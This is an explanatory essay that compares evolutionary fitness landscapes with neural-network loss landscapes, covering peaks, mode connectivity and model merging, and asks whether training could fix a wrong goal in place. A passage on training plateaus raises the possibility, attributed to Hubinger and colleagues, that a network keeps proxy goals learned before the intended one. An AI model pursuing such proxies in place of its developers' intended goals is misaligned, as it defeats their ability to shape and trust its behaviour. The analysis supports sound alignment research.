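Treating a genotype's comparisons with its 27 neighbours as independent coin tosses would greatly underestimate the number of peaks here. Each genotype would have a probability of 2⁻²⁷ of being fitter than all its neighbours, so the expected number of peaks in the entire landscape would be 0.002. The comparisons are not independent because they all involve the same genotype. A genotype that is fitter than 26 of its neighbours is probably very fit, and its chance of being fitter than the last is 27/28.

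Pahujani and Krug use this formula to reconcile Fisher and Wright. As the number of sites grows, the share of genotypes that are peaks shrinks towards zero, as Fisher expected. But the number of genotypes grows exponentially, so the number of peaks does too, as Wright expected.

Neither number measures how easily a population reaches a good peak. In *Evolutionary Accessibility of Mutational Pathways*, Franke, Klözer and colleagues (2011) studied the routes to the fittest genotype. They started from the genotype that differs from it at every site and checked whether fitness rises at every step along any of the shortest routes. With L sites and two alleles at each, there are L! such routes. On a fully random landscape, each has a 1/L! probability of rising all the way, so the expected number of uphill routes is one, whatever the size of the landscape. If neighbouring genotypes are even slightly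 alike in fitness, the number of routes grows faster with L than each route's chance of rising all the way shrinks. In their simulations of one model of this kind, the chance that at least one uphill route exists eventually rose as sites were added.

They also used measurements of a fungus, *Aspergillus niger*, with eight mutations that are each harmful alone. Of the 256 possible combinations, 186 had measured fitness, and the researchers treated the other 70 as lethal. Small subsets of the mutations varied widely. One set of four had a single peak, but only 9 of the 24 routes to it were uphill. Another had three peaks and no uphill route to the best one, and a third had four peaks and two uphill routes to the best one. On average, though, larger subsets had more uphill routes, as the models with similar neighbours predicted.

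Peaks are not always easier to reach when neighbouring genotypes have similar fitness. Srivastava and colleagues describe a standard model in which each site interacts with a few others. Its landscapes have fewer peaks than random ones, but uphill routes between distant genotypes disappear as the number of sites grows, because certain pairs of mutations block them whatever the rest of the genotype contains. But on a fully random landscape with many sites and four symbols per site, an average peak has an uphill route from about 53% of all genotypes. The number of peaks is therefore a poor guide to how accessible they are when comparing landscapes with different structures.

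### Two measured landscapes

The most complete test so far used the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues edited nine neighbouring letters of the gene, which encode three amino acids, into nearly every possible combination. They grew the bacteria together in the antibiotic, in six parallel cultures, and sequenced them before and after to see which variants had become more common. From this they measured the fitness of 99.7% of the 262,144 possible sequences.

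About 93% of the variants had a broken enzyme. The researchers excluded the broken variants with no working neighbours and studied the largest connected part of the rest, which contained 135,178 genotypes. This part had 514 peaks, of which 408 were less fit than the ordinary bacterium. Only 74 were high peaks, with strong resistance to the antibiotic.

When Papkou and colleagues simulated a million uphill walks from random starting points, 76.5% ended on a high peak, compared with the roughly one in seven expected if populations got stuck on peaks at random. In simulations of entire populations, with several mutations competing at once, 73% reached one. High peaks were so accessible because almost half of all genotypes had uphill routes to every one of the 74. Chance therefore affected which high peak a population reached much more than whether it reached one. The routes were short, averaging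 5.6 mutations.

The count of 514 peaks leaves out some of the measured genotypes. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes by Adaptive Walks*, included every measured genotype and found 4,055 peaks. Shuffling the fitness values at random among these genotypes gave an average of 9,342 peaks, almost exactly what the 1/28 formula predicts, so the real landscape has 43% as many peaks as a random one. Papkou and colleagues had described their smaller landscape as about as rugged as possible, because the formula predicts 644 peaks for its 18,029 working genotypes. Li and Zhang point out that a working genotype surrounded by broken ones has a better chance than 1/28 of being a peak. When they shuffled only the working genotypes, they got 1,487 peaks, nearly three times the 514 in the real landscape.

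They also found that easy access to high peaks is not a general rule. In six measured landscapes, the proportion of walks that ended on the top 14% of peaks ranged from 32% to 97%, compared with about 25% in random landscapes. Higher peaks had larger catchment areas in every landscape, but this did not guarantee that most walks would reach them. Walks in the measured landscapes generally reached high peaks no more often than walks in a simple model of the same size with a similar share of peaks. In that model, fitness rises towards one best genotype, with random variation added.

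The TetR landscape is harder to search. TetR is a bacterial protein that switches off certain genes by attaching to the DNA next to them. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024), in *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR*, varied eight letters of the site where it attaches and measured how strongly each version repressed a gene for a fluorescent protein. They assumed that stronger repression is fitter rather than measuring fitness, and acknowledge that this is true only in some environments. Among 17,765 variants they found 2,092 peaks. Only 58 of these repressed the gene more strongly than the natural site, and about 20% of simulated walks reached one of the 58.

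| Landscape | Genotypes analysed | Peaks | Peaks after shuffling | Walks reaching a high peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHFR, connected part | 135,178 | 514 | 5,913 (1,487 if only working genotypes are shuffled) | 76.5% (top 14% of peaks) |
| DHFR, all measured | 261,382 | 4,055 | 9,342 | 69% (top 14% of peaks) |
| TetR | 17,765 | 2,092 | 2,721 | 20% (top 3% of peaks) |

Missing data make the TetR count hard to interpret. Varying eight DNA letters gives 65,536 possible sequences, but only 27% passed the quality checks. Each sequence has 24 neighbours, of which on average about eight had reliable measurements. If fitness were random and every neighbour were measured, 1/25 of the sequences, or 4%, would be peaks. With only eight measured neighbours, 1/9, or 11%, would appear to be peaks. The observed share was 12%, so some of these peaks probably have a fitter, unmeasured neighbour.

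Westmann and colleagues argue that the sampling did little harm, because strong and weak sites had about the same share of their neighbours measured. That rules out one kind of bias, but unmeasured neighbours still inflate the number of peaks at every height. Their comparison with shuffled data is more useful, because the shuffled landscapes have the same gaps. The real landscape had only 23% fewer peaks than the shuffled ones, so it is still very rugged. The gaps may also have removed some uphill routes, in which case the 20% figure would be too low.

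The same group has since mapped the binding sites of three other bacterial proteins. In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* (2026), Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner found more than 2,000 peaks in each landscape, with a third to a half of the genotypes missing. Only 10 to 15% of walks ended above the natural site. That was almost three times the share on shuffled landscapes, but most simulated populations still got stuck lower down.

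So selection can stop early, and on some landscapes it usually does. But all of these experiments varied at most 15 sites and held everything else fixed. When a bacterium is at a peak in the nine-letter experiment, none of the 27 possible single-letter changes improves its fitness, but millions more are possible across its whole genome. Some of those may open a route around a fitness valley, and some routes get across valleys through genotypes of equal fitness. Small experiments are therefore likely to overestimate how often populations are permanently trapped.

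### Bad minima and endless valleys in training

A very small network can get stuck. For example, a single neuron could output its input times a weight w if the result is positive and zero otherwise, and be trained to return 1 when the input is 1. At w = −1, the output is 0 and the loss is 1. Any small change in w leaves the output at 0, so there is no slope to follow, although w = 1 would give a loss of zero.

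Suppose a network adds up the outputs of m such neurons, each with its own weight and a random starting sign. Training fails only if all the weights start out negative, because one positive weight is enough to correct the error. Here the starting signs really are independent, so the chance of failure is 2⁻ᵐ. Going from one neuron to ten reduces it from one half to about one in a thousand.

More realistic networks show the same benefit of size. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, cite proofs that bad minima exist in networks with few or no spare neurons, and that extremely wide networks have none under general conditions. They also trained networks of one to five neurons to reproduce a curved surface. In 10 to 30% of runs, depending on the set-up, two neurons ended up with identical input weights, so the network computed only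 what a smaller one could. It was stuck on a plateau, and small nudges did not free it. Adding the usual constant (a bias) to each neuron's input removed nearly all these plateaus.

They also found valleys that go on forever. Suppose two neurons have almost the same input weights, and their outputs are multiplied by 100 and −100. Their sum then approximates the slope of the neuron's fixed function, much as dividing a small change in distance by a small change in time approximates a speed. A single neuron cannot compute this slope. The approximation improves as the two sets of input weights get closer and the multipliers grow, so the multipliers head towards infinity while the loss falls more and more slowly. If you watch only the loss, training seems to have reached a flat minimum. Martinelli and colleagues found that training from ordinary random starts entered these valleys with substantial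 probability, more often when the target function was rough. The losses there were about the same as at ordinary minima.

Even where a way down exists, finding it can take a long time. If the two-weight network starts near its saddle, at a = b = 0.001, and each step moves each weight downhill by 0.1 times its slope, both weights grow by about 20% per step and pass 0.5 after roughly 35 steps. Starting a thousand times closer to the saddle adds only about 38 steps. The three-weight network, with loss (abc − 1)², takes much longer because the slope for each weight near the saddle is proportional to the product of the other two, which is tiny when both are small. From 0.001, the weights need about 5,000 steps to reach 0.5, and from one millionth they need about five million.

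Deep networks can also contain saddles of this kind, as Huang and Deng warn. For the evolution argument, slow escape is the more serious way of getting stuck. If training ends on a long plateau, the network keeps whatever it learned first, even if there is no local minimum nearby. If the network learns proxies before the intended goal, as Hubinger and colleagues think possible, stopping too soon could leave it with the proxies. The loss could still fall further, but developers who don't know how low it can go might think training had finished.

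### Peaks that are too far away

Evolution also has a version of this problem. In 2019 Artem Kaznatcheev, who studies evolution with the tools of computer science, constructed landscapes with only one peak that selection still cannot reach in any reasonable time. As Srivastava and colleagues describe the result, the population always moves uphill to the fittest neighbouring genotype, yet the number of steps it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the number of genes. In one of his landscapes with 120 sites, a population that took one step every second would need longer than the universe has existed to reach the peak.

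The path to the peak can take more than 120 mutations, even though no genotype with two alleles per site is farther than that from the peak, because the fittest neighbour is often farther from the peak than the current genotype. The population therefore has to reverse mutations and make them again repeatedly, and each change improves fitness in the genotype it has at the time.

Srivastava and colleagues caution against applying this directly to nature. Nobody knows whether real landscapes have such a structure, and always taking the best available mutation is a crude model of selection. The result does show that the absence of local peaks does not guarantee a good outcome. It also separates two easily confused explanations of a poor outcome, that no better step was available and that there was too little time to take all the steps.

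### Were humans stuck?

Human indifference to genetic fitness is a case of evolution getting stuck only if our ancestors were at a local peak and could not reach a fitter genotype whose bearers cared about spreading their genes. No one has measured a fitness landscape for the genes that influence human motives, so this is a matter of judgement, but neither condition seems to describe human evolution very well.

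It is far from clear that such people would have been fitter, since ordinary appetites led to roughly the right behavior without all the calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares would point to their squirrel example and say that selection produced the hoarding instinct because planning was harder to reach. That would be a case of selection settling on the first adequate solution. But squirrels may have failed to become planners because the uphill path was very long, with no valley in the way. The example alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

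People today don't seem to be at a peak either. Wright noted in 1935 that when a drastic change in conditions moves the optimum, steady selection follows until the population has caught up. Contraception is that sort of change. Before it, a desire for sex was usually enough to produce children, but now the desire for children matters much more. If people inherit any differences in how much they want children, selection should favour those who want them more. Humans would then be on an upward slope, with only two or three generations since the contraceptive pill to start climbing it. On this view, we are indifferent to fitness because selection hasn't caught up yet, and that indifference might shrink over thousands of years if conditions stayed the same.

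The original outcome also seems to have been a good solution, since hunger, lust and affection served fitness well in the conditions where selection shaped them. The network trained on red doors likewise reached a loss of zero. Even if selection had taken our ancestors to the top of a perfectly smooth landscape with one peak, they would still have invented condoms if they were having children because they enjoyed sex.

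## Are good solutions connected to one another?

A population stuck at a peak in a nine-letter experiment may still be able to leave it through mutations in letters that the experimenters held fixed. How often such routes exist depends on whether the good genotypes in the whole space are isolated or joined by chains of single mutations that never lower fitness. Machine-learning researchers ask the same question about weight settings with low loss. The answer matters to the evolution argument because a search that reaches an isolated solution is stuck with the goal it found there, while a search among connected solutions could in principle move to a better goal without first getting worse at the task.

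### Word ladders and neutral networks

The British biologist John Maynard Smith explained the problem with a word game in *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space* (1970). The player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and each step must produce a real word, as in WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. The words represent proteins, the letters represent amino acids, and the rule about real words represents the requirement that every protein along the way must work. Maynard Smith concluded that if natural selection produced working proteins, they must form a connected network. In this they would resemble four-letter words, which can usually be turned into another real word by changing one letter, rather than eight-letter words, which often cannot.

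Biologists were able to study such networks in detail using RNA. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of base (A, C, G and U) that folds back on itself where its bases form pairs. A computer can predict the pattern of pairs from the sequence, and a great many sequences produce the same pattern. The pattern is a phenotype, a trait that the genotype produces. A neutral network is a set of genotypes with the same phenotype, joined by single mutations.

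Reidys, Stadler and Schuster, in *Generic Properties of Combinatory Maps*, treated the sequences that fold into one structure as a random scatter of points in the space of all sequences. They found that these points join up into a network spanning the whole space once the share of neighbours with the same structure passes a threshold. For an alphabet of κ letters, the threshold is

1 − κ^(−1/(κ−1)),

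which is 0.5 for two letters, 0.37 for the four letters of RNA and 0.15 for the twenty amino acids.

Counting the isolated sequences shows where the formula comes from. Suppose that each of the κⁿ sequences of length n has the right structure with probability λ, independently of the rest. A sequence is isolated if it has the right structure and none of its (κ − 1)n neighbours does. The expected number of isolated sequences is therefore

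λ[κ(1 − λ)^(κ−1)]ⁿ.

As the sequences get longer, the expected number of isolated sequences grows without limit if the part in square brackets is greater than 1, and shrinks toward zero if it is less than 1. At the threshold, the part in brackets equals 1. With four letters and a length of 20, we expect about 170 isolated sequences at λ = 0.3 and about 0.0001 at λ = 0.45. In random graphs of this kind, isolated points are the last obstacle to complete connection, so when they disappear the whole set is almost certainly connected.

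Real RNA departs from this model because paired bases cannot change independently. The allowed pairs are GC, GU and AU, and their reversals CG, UG and UA. Single mutations can change GC to GU and then to AU, or CG to UG and then to UA. Moving from any of the first three pairs to any of the reversed ones requires breaking the pair first or changing both bases at once. Sequences with the same structure can therefore form several separate neutral networks, however common those sequences are.

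Evolution also doesn't need all good solutions to be connected. At λ = 0.3, the 170 isolated sequences are a tiny share of the 330 billion or so that have the right structure. The evolutionary biologist Sergey Gavrilets studied how common viable genotypes must be to form a large connected network across the space. If they are scattered at random, roughly one genotype in N must be viable, where N is the number of neighbours each genotype has. When viable genotypes are rarer than that, each has on average less than one viable neighbour, so chains of them soon run out. A gene of 1,000 letters has 3,000 neighbours, so about one viable genotype in 3,000 would be enough.

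Gavrilets called the resulting picture a holey landscape. It is a level surface of viable genotypes, with no significant peaks or valleys and with holes where the inviable genotypes would be. The DHFR results partly fit this picture. About 7% of the variants had a working enzyme, which is above the threshold of about 3.7% for genotypes with 27 neighbours. But the working variants differed considerably in fitness, and the part of the landscape that Papkou and colleagues analysed still had 514 peaks. The holey picture describes which genotypes a population can survive with, but it leaves out the smaller fitness differences that selection also acts on.

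### Walking between two ribozymes

In 2000, two biologists at the Whitehead Institute looked for the edges of neutral networks in real molecules, using two ribozymes, which are RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions. One, found in a laboratory search through random sequences, joins another piece of RNA to its own end. The other, from the hepatitis delta virus, cuts itself at a particular place. Both have fewer than 90 letters. They share no ancestor, and their sequences are no more alike than expected by chance.

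The researchers designed a sequence that could fold into either shape, though the two shapes have no base pairs in common. It was 42 changes away from the joining ribozyme and 44 from the cutting one. It did both jobs, but badly. It joined RNA 460 times faster than the comparable reaction without a catalyst and cut itself 70 times faster. Changing one letter made it 90 times better at joining, and changing a different letter made it 120 times better at cutting. One more change to each brought the joiner within a factor of 15 of the original joining ribozyme's speed and the cutter within a factor of two of the original cutting ribozyme's. These two molecules were only four changes apart, though they had different shapes and jobs.

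They then built routes from the middle back to both originals, changing at most two letters per step. Nearly half the letters could change while the activity stayed within a factor of seven of the original's.

So neutral networks can reach very far and pass very close to one another, but this doesn't show that a population would travel along them. The researchers chose each step deliberately and discarded any sequence with less than a tenth of the original activity. Some steps needed two changes at once, and a sevenfold loss of speed could easily matter to an organism. Activity at the crossing was too low for the researchers to call the passage neutral. They suggested that a population might cross anyway if the new function was valuable enough to make up for performing the old one badly. *The hammerhead self-cleaving motif as a precursor to complex endonucleolytic ribozymes* later reported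 a similar crossing between two natural ribozymes.

### When connection helps a population climb

Moving along a neutral network does not change a population's fitness, but it can bring the population next to fitter phenotypes. In their theory review, Srivastava and colleagues discuss simulations from 2022 that measured this effect in simplified models of RNA folding, protein folding and self-assembling blocks. The researchers who ran the simulations gave every phenotype a random fitness, then checked whether a path without any drop in fitness led from a randomly chosen phenotype to the fittest one. They called the probability of such a path the landscape's navigability.

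Navigability was above 60% in every model except two models of protein folding, where it was about 1% or less. The researchers then swapped phenotypes between randomly chosen genotypes, which breaks up the neutral networks but leaves each phenotype as common as before. After the swap, navigability fell from 67% to zero in one protein model and to 38% for RNA of 12 letters. It also fell sharply when only a few sites could mutate, which supports the suspicion that small experiments make populations look more trapped than they are. With all sites free to mutate, paths existed between nearly all pairs of natural RNA structures of 20 to 40 letters, though more of the searches ran out of computing time as the molecules got longer.

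Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, worked out what produces the effect. They treat each neutral network as a single point whose neighbours are all the other phenotypes along its edge. If it has ε such neighbours and fitness is random, the chance that the whole network is a peak is

1/(ε + 1).

This is the same formula as the earlier one for single genotypes, which gave 1/28 for nine letters of DNA, except that it counts neighbouring phenotypes instead of neighbouring genotypes. A network that borders 99 other phenotypes has a 1% chance of being a peak. The prediction matched simulations on nine models. A high rate of neutral mutation mattered only indirectly, because large networks tend to border more phenotypes, and a large network that bordered few of them would still have a relatively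 high chance of being a peak.

Chemistry also affects whether populations reach the highest fitness. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* compares ten sets of rules about which bases can pair. More than 80% of simulated populations reached the highest fitness under only three of these sets, including the one that real RNA follows.

A population can fail to reach a target even in a very well-connected landscape. The theory review by Srivastava and colleagues gives the example of Biomorphs, a model in which a few numerical genes control how a branching figure grows. When similar shapes had similar fitness, paths to the target shapes usually existed, but very few simulated populations reached them. On average, 32% of the populations were still drifting after a million steps, and the other 68% had ended at a local peak.

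### What a second hidden unit adds

The network with the loss (ab − 1)² shows how an extra dimension gets round a barrier. It has one hidden unit, a neuron between the input and the output, with a weight a leading in and a weight b leading out. The loss is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but these points lie on separate branches of the curve ab = 1. Any path between them has to take a from positive to negative. When a is zero, the output is zero and the loss is 1, whatever b is, so with only these two weights every path has to cross the barrier.

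Now add a second hidden unit. The weights into the units are a = (a₁, a₂), the weights out are b = (b₁, b₂), and the output is a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. The loss is (a·b − 1)². The two old solutions are still there, as a = b = (1, 0) and a = b = (−1, 0), with the second unit idle. But a path now joins them:

a = b = (cos t, sin t), for t from 0 to π.

Along this path a·b = cos²t + sin²t = 1, so the loss is zero throughout. Halfway along, at (0, 1), the first unit's weights are zero and the second unit produces the whole output. The loss is still 1 at the midpoint of the straight line between the two solutions, because all four weights are zero there.

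The theoretical biologist Michael Conrad proposed that evolution crosses valleys in much the same way, by what he called an extradimensional bypass. In the two-gene example, changing either the lock gene or the key gene alone spoils the fit. But an accident of copying might give the organism a spare lock gene without lowering its fitness. The spare can mutate while the old lock still works with the old key. When the key mutates as well, it fits the spare, and the organism has the better pair. It can then lose the old lock, having had a working pair throughout.

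Adding a dimension has the same mathematical effect on fitness landscapes and loss landscapes, provided that the added gene or unit can sit idle without affecting the rest. The smaller space becomes a slice of the larger one, so every path in it still exists and new ones may appear outside it. But more paths to the best solution do not always make it easier to find, because an extra dimension can also add paths that lead elsewhere. In one model that Srivastava and colleagues review, allowing more alleles per site produced more uphill paths to the highest peak but lowered the estimated probability of reaching it.

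### Paths between trained networks

If you train two large networks from different random starts, the loss usually rises steeply in the middle of the straight line between their weights. Researchers therefore tended to picture each solution as a separate valley surrounded by higher loss. In 2018, two groups, led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler, found that curved paths of low loss connect such networks, a property called mode connectivity. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that most of the supposed oddities of deep learning also occur in much simpler models, but counts mode connectivity among deep learning's relatively distinctive features.

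Garipov's group fixed the two trained networks as the ends of a curve and trained its bends to lower the loss all along it. Draxler's group started with a chain of networks along the straight line and moved the chain toward lower loss. The two-unit example shows what such training does. Two straight pieces that meet at a = b = (0, c) can replace the straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). At c = 1, the highest loss on the path is 0.25, compared with 1 on the straight line. Moving the bend to about c = 1.19 lowers that maximum to 0.17. According to Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, two straight pieces are often enough to keep the loss almost constant in real networks.

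Kuditipudi and colleagues also explain why such paths exist. Their proof alternates between two moves. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can change freely, because nothing downstream depends on them. And work can shift from one set of units to another by changing only the last layer of weights, where the loss has no bumps. The same moves join the two solutions of the two-unit network by straight steps:

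| After step | Weights in, a | Weights out, b | Why the loss stays at zero during the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | the second unit has no outgoing weight |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | the units are identical, so they can trade work |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | the first unit has no outgoing weight |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | the first unit takes over as fast as the second gives up |
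| 5 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | the second unit has no outgoing weight |

For larger networks, the proof requires that about half the hidden units in each layer can be removed, with the others scaled up to compensate, with only a small increase in loss. Any two such solutions are connected by a path on which the loss exceeds that of the worse solution by no more than this increase. The path is made of straight segments, and their number grows in proportion to the number of layers. If the networks also tolerate random noise in their hidden layers, ten segments are enough.

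Trained networks are thus connected largely because they have spare capacity, and neutral networks seem to be connected for a similar reason. Srivastava and colleagues mention in their review that the common features of genotype–phenotype maps could arise because some sites in a genotype do not affect the phenotype. These sites can mutate freely, like the incoming weights of a disconnected unit, and a later mutation elsewhere may bring them into use. But a genotype has to make each change in one jump, and a jump of the right size may not be available, as the paired bases of RNA show. An idle unit can change smoothly until it copies a working one, and its outgoing weight can then rise gradually from zero.

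Not all good solutions are connected. Kuditipudi and colleagues construct a network that has more weights than it needs but still has separate global minima. Huang and Deng describe a proof by Quynh Nguyen that in sufficiently large networks of a common type, all the global minima belong to one connected set. The two results are compatible because Nguyen's proof requires far more spare capacity. The first hidden layer must have at least twice as many units as there are training examples, so a network trained on billions of examples would need billions of units in that layer. Experiments find connected solutions in much smaller networks, but only among the solutions that gradient descent tends to reach.

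Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) ran the largest of these surveys, *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, training thousands of networks of different sizes on data of varying quality. They joined pairs of trained networks with curves like those of Garipov's group and looked for a loss barrier. Networks were poorly connected when they were small or when many of the training labels were wrong. When networks were poorly connected, training them all the way to zero loss could make them less accurate on new data. The survey covered mostly image classifiers but also included German-to-English translation with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

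If these results extend to the largest models, barriers in the landscape probably would not hold a trained network to the wrong goal. That weakens one reason for thinking a bad result would be permanent, but it does not make a bad result less likely. In the door example, a straight line of zero loss connects the network that recognises doors to the one that recognises redness. Yang and colleagues likewise found well-connected landscapes whose trained networks produced quite different outputs. How far connected networks share internal mechanisms is a separate question. In the door example, the trainer can use a blue door to move the network along the line to the intended solution without making it worse on red doors along the way.

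### Hidden units in a different order

Many of the separate solutions are really the same network with its parts rearranged. If two hidden units in a layer trade places and take all their weights with them, the network computes exactly the same function. Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019), in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, start from the number of such rearrangements. A network with d − 1 hidden layers of n units each has

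(n!)^(d−1)

equivalent versions of every solution. For two hidden layers of ten units, that is about 13 trillion.

Brea and colleagues also describe a path between these versions. They gradually bring two units' incoming weights together until they are identical, adjusting the other weights to keep the loss as low as possible. The two units then do the same thing, so they can be swapped, and the path runs back in reverse with their labels exchanged. At the meeting point, the network can do only what a network with one fewer unit could do, so the loss there depends on how much the last unit reduces it. A single unit tends to matter less in a larger network, which is another reason larger networks are easier to connect. From the meeting point, all the other units in the layer can also change places without raising the loss further.

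The order of the units also affects the loss along the straight line between two networks. Let one network have a = b = (1, 0) and another have a = b = (0, 1). They produce the same output, but one uses its first unit and the other its second. Averaging their weights gives a = b = (0.5, 0.5), with an output of 0.5 and a loss of 0.25. If you first swap the labels of the second network's units, the two networks become identical and their average has zero loss.

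Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that straight lines between separately trained networks cross a barrier mainly because the networks' units are ordered differently. They proposed that, with the right reordering, most solutions found by SGD would have linear mode connectivity, meaning that the loss stays low along the straight line between them. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues then developed methods for matching the units of two networks, which removed nearly all of the barrier between some separately trained image classifiers. The methods worked best for very wide networks. Narrower ones often kept a barrier, so either the conjecture is false for them or nobody has found the right matching.

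With three or more networks, the pairwise matchings can be inconsistent. Following a unit's matches from network A to B, then to C and back to A, may lead to a different unit. In *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) avoids this by matching every network's units to one common ordering. The networks' weights can then be averaged without treating any one network as the reference.

Chromosomes rarely need this kind of repair. Members of a species inherit their genes in nearly the same order from common ancestors, and matching chromosomes line up before they exchange pieces. Computer scientists have also bred neural networks by combining parts of two parents, but the parents' units may not match. If a child of the two networks above takes its first unit from one parent and its second from the other, it is either a = b = (1, 1), with an output of 2, or a = b = (0, 0), with an output of 0, depending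 on which parent supplies which unit. Either way the child has a loss of 1, though both parents have a loss of 0. Researchers call this the competing conventions problem. In 2002, Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen reduced it by numbering each new connection when it first appeared, so that crossover could line up parts with a common origin.

The same failure happens in plants. Some strains of thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*) carry two copies of a gene for making the amino acid histidine. The copy that no longer works differs between strains, but each strain is healthy. When two strains with different broken copies are crossed, the first generation is also healthy because it has one working version of each copy. In the next generation, a plant has a one in four chance of inheriting no working version of the first copy and the same chance for the second, so about one in sixteen has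 neither and fails to develop properly. Such a plant corresponds to the network with a = b = (0, 0). Both fail because the same job was done in different locations in the two parents, and the offspring got neither working part.

### Mixing solutions that developed apart

Hybrids can also fail when their parents' genes work well. The geneticists Theodosius Dobzhansky and Hermann Muller explained how this can happen without either population crossing a valley. In their model, an ancestral population with genotype 00 splits in two, and one population evolves to 10 and the other to 01. All three genotypes are healthy. A hybrid that inherits both mutations is 11, a combination that selection has never acted on, and it may be sterile or die. Biologists call such a pair of genes a Dobzhansky–Muller incompatibility. In Gavrilets's picture, the hybrid is in a hole, and the two populations have evolved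 around opposite sides of it.

The parents are still connected, because 10, 00 and 01 form a path on which every genotype is healthy. The two-unit network also has a path of constant loss around the barrier, although the loss is high in the middle of the straight line. In both landscapes, a connected set of good solutions can contain two members whose mixture is bad. But a hybrid inherits whole alleles, while an engineer usually averages weights, and averaging can do much less damage.

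Suppose a network has one hidden unit and weights a = b = 1, and two engineers separately retrain it to output 2. One doubles a and the other doubles b, so both reach a loss of zero. A hybrid with both changes outputs 4 and has a loss of 4, which is worse than the loss of 1 before retraining. Averaging the two solutions gives a = b = 1.5, an output of 2.25 and a loss of only 0.0625. The hybrid does badly because of epistasis in the strict sense, since the effect of doubling one weight depends on whether the other has already doubled.

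This problem arises in model merging, the subject of Crisostomi's thesis, whenever the networks being combined were fine-tuned (trained further) for different tasks. Practitioners subtract the original weights from each fine-tuned network to get a task vector, the list of changes made by fine-tuning. They then add several task vectors to the original network, usually after scaling them down. In the last example, the task vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and halving both before adding them gives the average. Crisostomi finds that the changes to each layer are concentrated in a few directions, and uses these directions to reduce interference between tasks. One method in the thesis searches for good combinations with an evolutionary algorithm, and reduces the computation needed to evaluate them by a factor of up to 50. In tests on language models, it transferred mathematical skill from one language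 to another by merging models that shared a base.

Merging often works without any reordering when the networks share an origin. In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues tested how much shared training this requires. They copied a network at some point in its training, then finished training the two copies on the same data in different random orders. When they copied the network at the start, the straight line between the finished networks usually crossed a barrier, except in very simple cases. When they copied it after a fairly short period of training, with most of the training still to come, the barrier disappeared.

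A recent common ancestor also makes hybrids more likely to succeed, but species and networks differ in how much the time apart matters. Two populations that differ at ten genes have 45 pairs of genes that could clash, and two that differ at a hundred have 4,950. Incompatibilities should therefore accumulate faster the longer the populations stay apart. In Frankle's experiments, the moment of separation mattered more than the time spent apart. Copies of a network that separated early enough in training ended up with a barrier between them, and copies that separated a little later did not, although they spent almost as long apart.

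## Do equally good solutions behave alike in new conditions?

A path of low loss between two networks guarantees only that the networks along it do well on the training data. The door-recogniser and the redness-recogniser lie on a straight line of zero loss, but they classify a blue door differently. The evolution argument relies on cases like this, so we need to know how often real networks and real genotypes differ in this way, and when a difference in behaviour is also a difference in goals.

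### What a network ignores

Very different weights can compute the same function, so comparing weights makes it hard to tell whether two networks solve a problem in the same way. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) instead compare what the networks ignore. They assume that several independent factors produce each input, such as an object's shape and the background behind it. They change one factor at random, keep the other factors and the correct answer fixed, and call a network invariant to that factor if its loss does not rise. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same factors. Testing one factor at a time is enough, because a network that ignores each of two factors also ignores simultaneous changes to both.

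The correct score for a red door is 1. The door-recogniser (u = 1, v = 0) still outputs 1 if the colour changes, so it is invariant to colour. The redness-recogniser (u = 0, v = 1/3) still outputs 1 if another red object replaces the door, so it is invariant to the kind of object. The network that gradient descent found (u = 0.1, v = 0.3) is invariant to neither, since its output falls sharply if the colour changes and slightly if the object does. Under this definition, it therefore counts as different from the redness-recogniser, although the two behave almost identically. With real networks, it makes more sense to measure how far the accuracy falls.

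Lubana and colleagues deliberately trained networks to rely on different features. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and added a box three pixels wide to the pictures, in a position that gave away the class. They trained ResNet-18 networks, a common design for image recognition, either with the boxes or without them. The networks trained with boxes learned to rely on the box, while the others had to use the picture itself. Moving the boxes to random places badly hurt the performance of the networks trained with them but made no difference to the others.

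Both kinds of network do well on pictures with the boxes in their proper places. The straight line between them still crosses a barrier, and matching up their hidden units does not remove it. A path with a single bend avoids the barrier. But a path that keeps accuracy high on pictures with boxes does not keep it high when the boxes move or disappear, because the networks along the path change what they rely on.

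From results like these, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if the loss does not stay low along the straight line between them. They exclude barriers that come only from rearranging a network's parts. Otherwise the conjecture would fail even for the two-weight network, where (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function but have a barrier between them. They prove a version of the conjecture only for networks with one hidden layer and artificial data. In that setting, the loss can stay at zero along the line only if the same hidden units switch on for the same inputs in both networks. Networks that rely on features of different complexity cannot meet this condition.

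A barrier between two networks suggests that they may behave differently in new conditions, but, as Lubana and colleagues acknowledge, the absence of a barrier doesn't show that they will behave alike. For example, no barrier separates the door-recogniser from the redness-recogniser, even though they rely on different features.

### Retraining on clean examples

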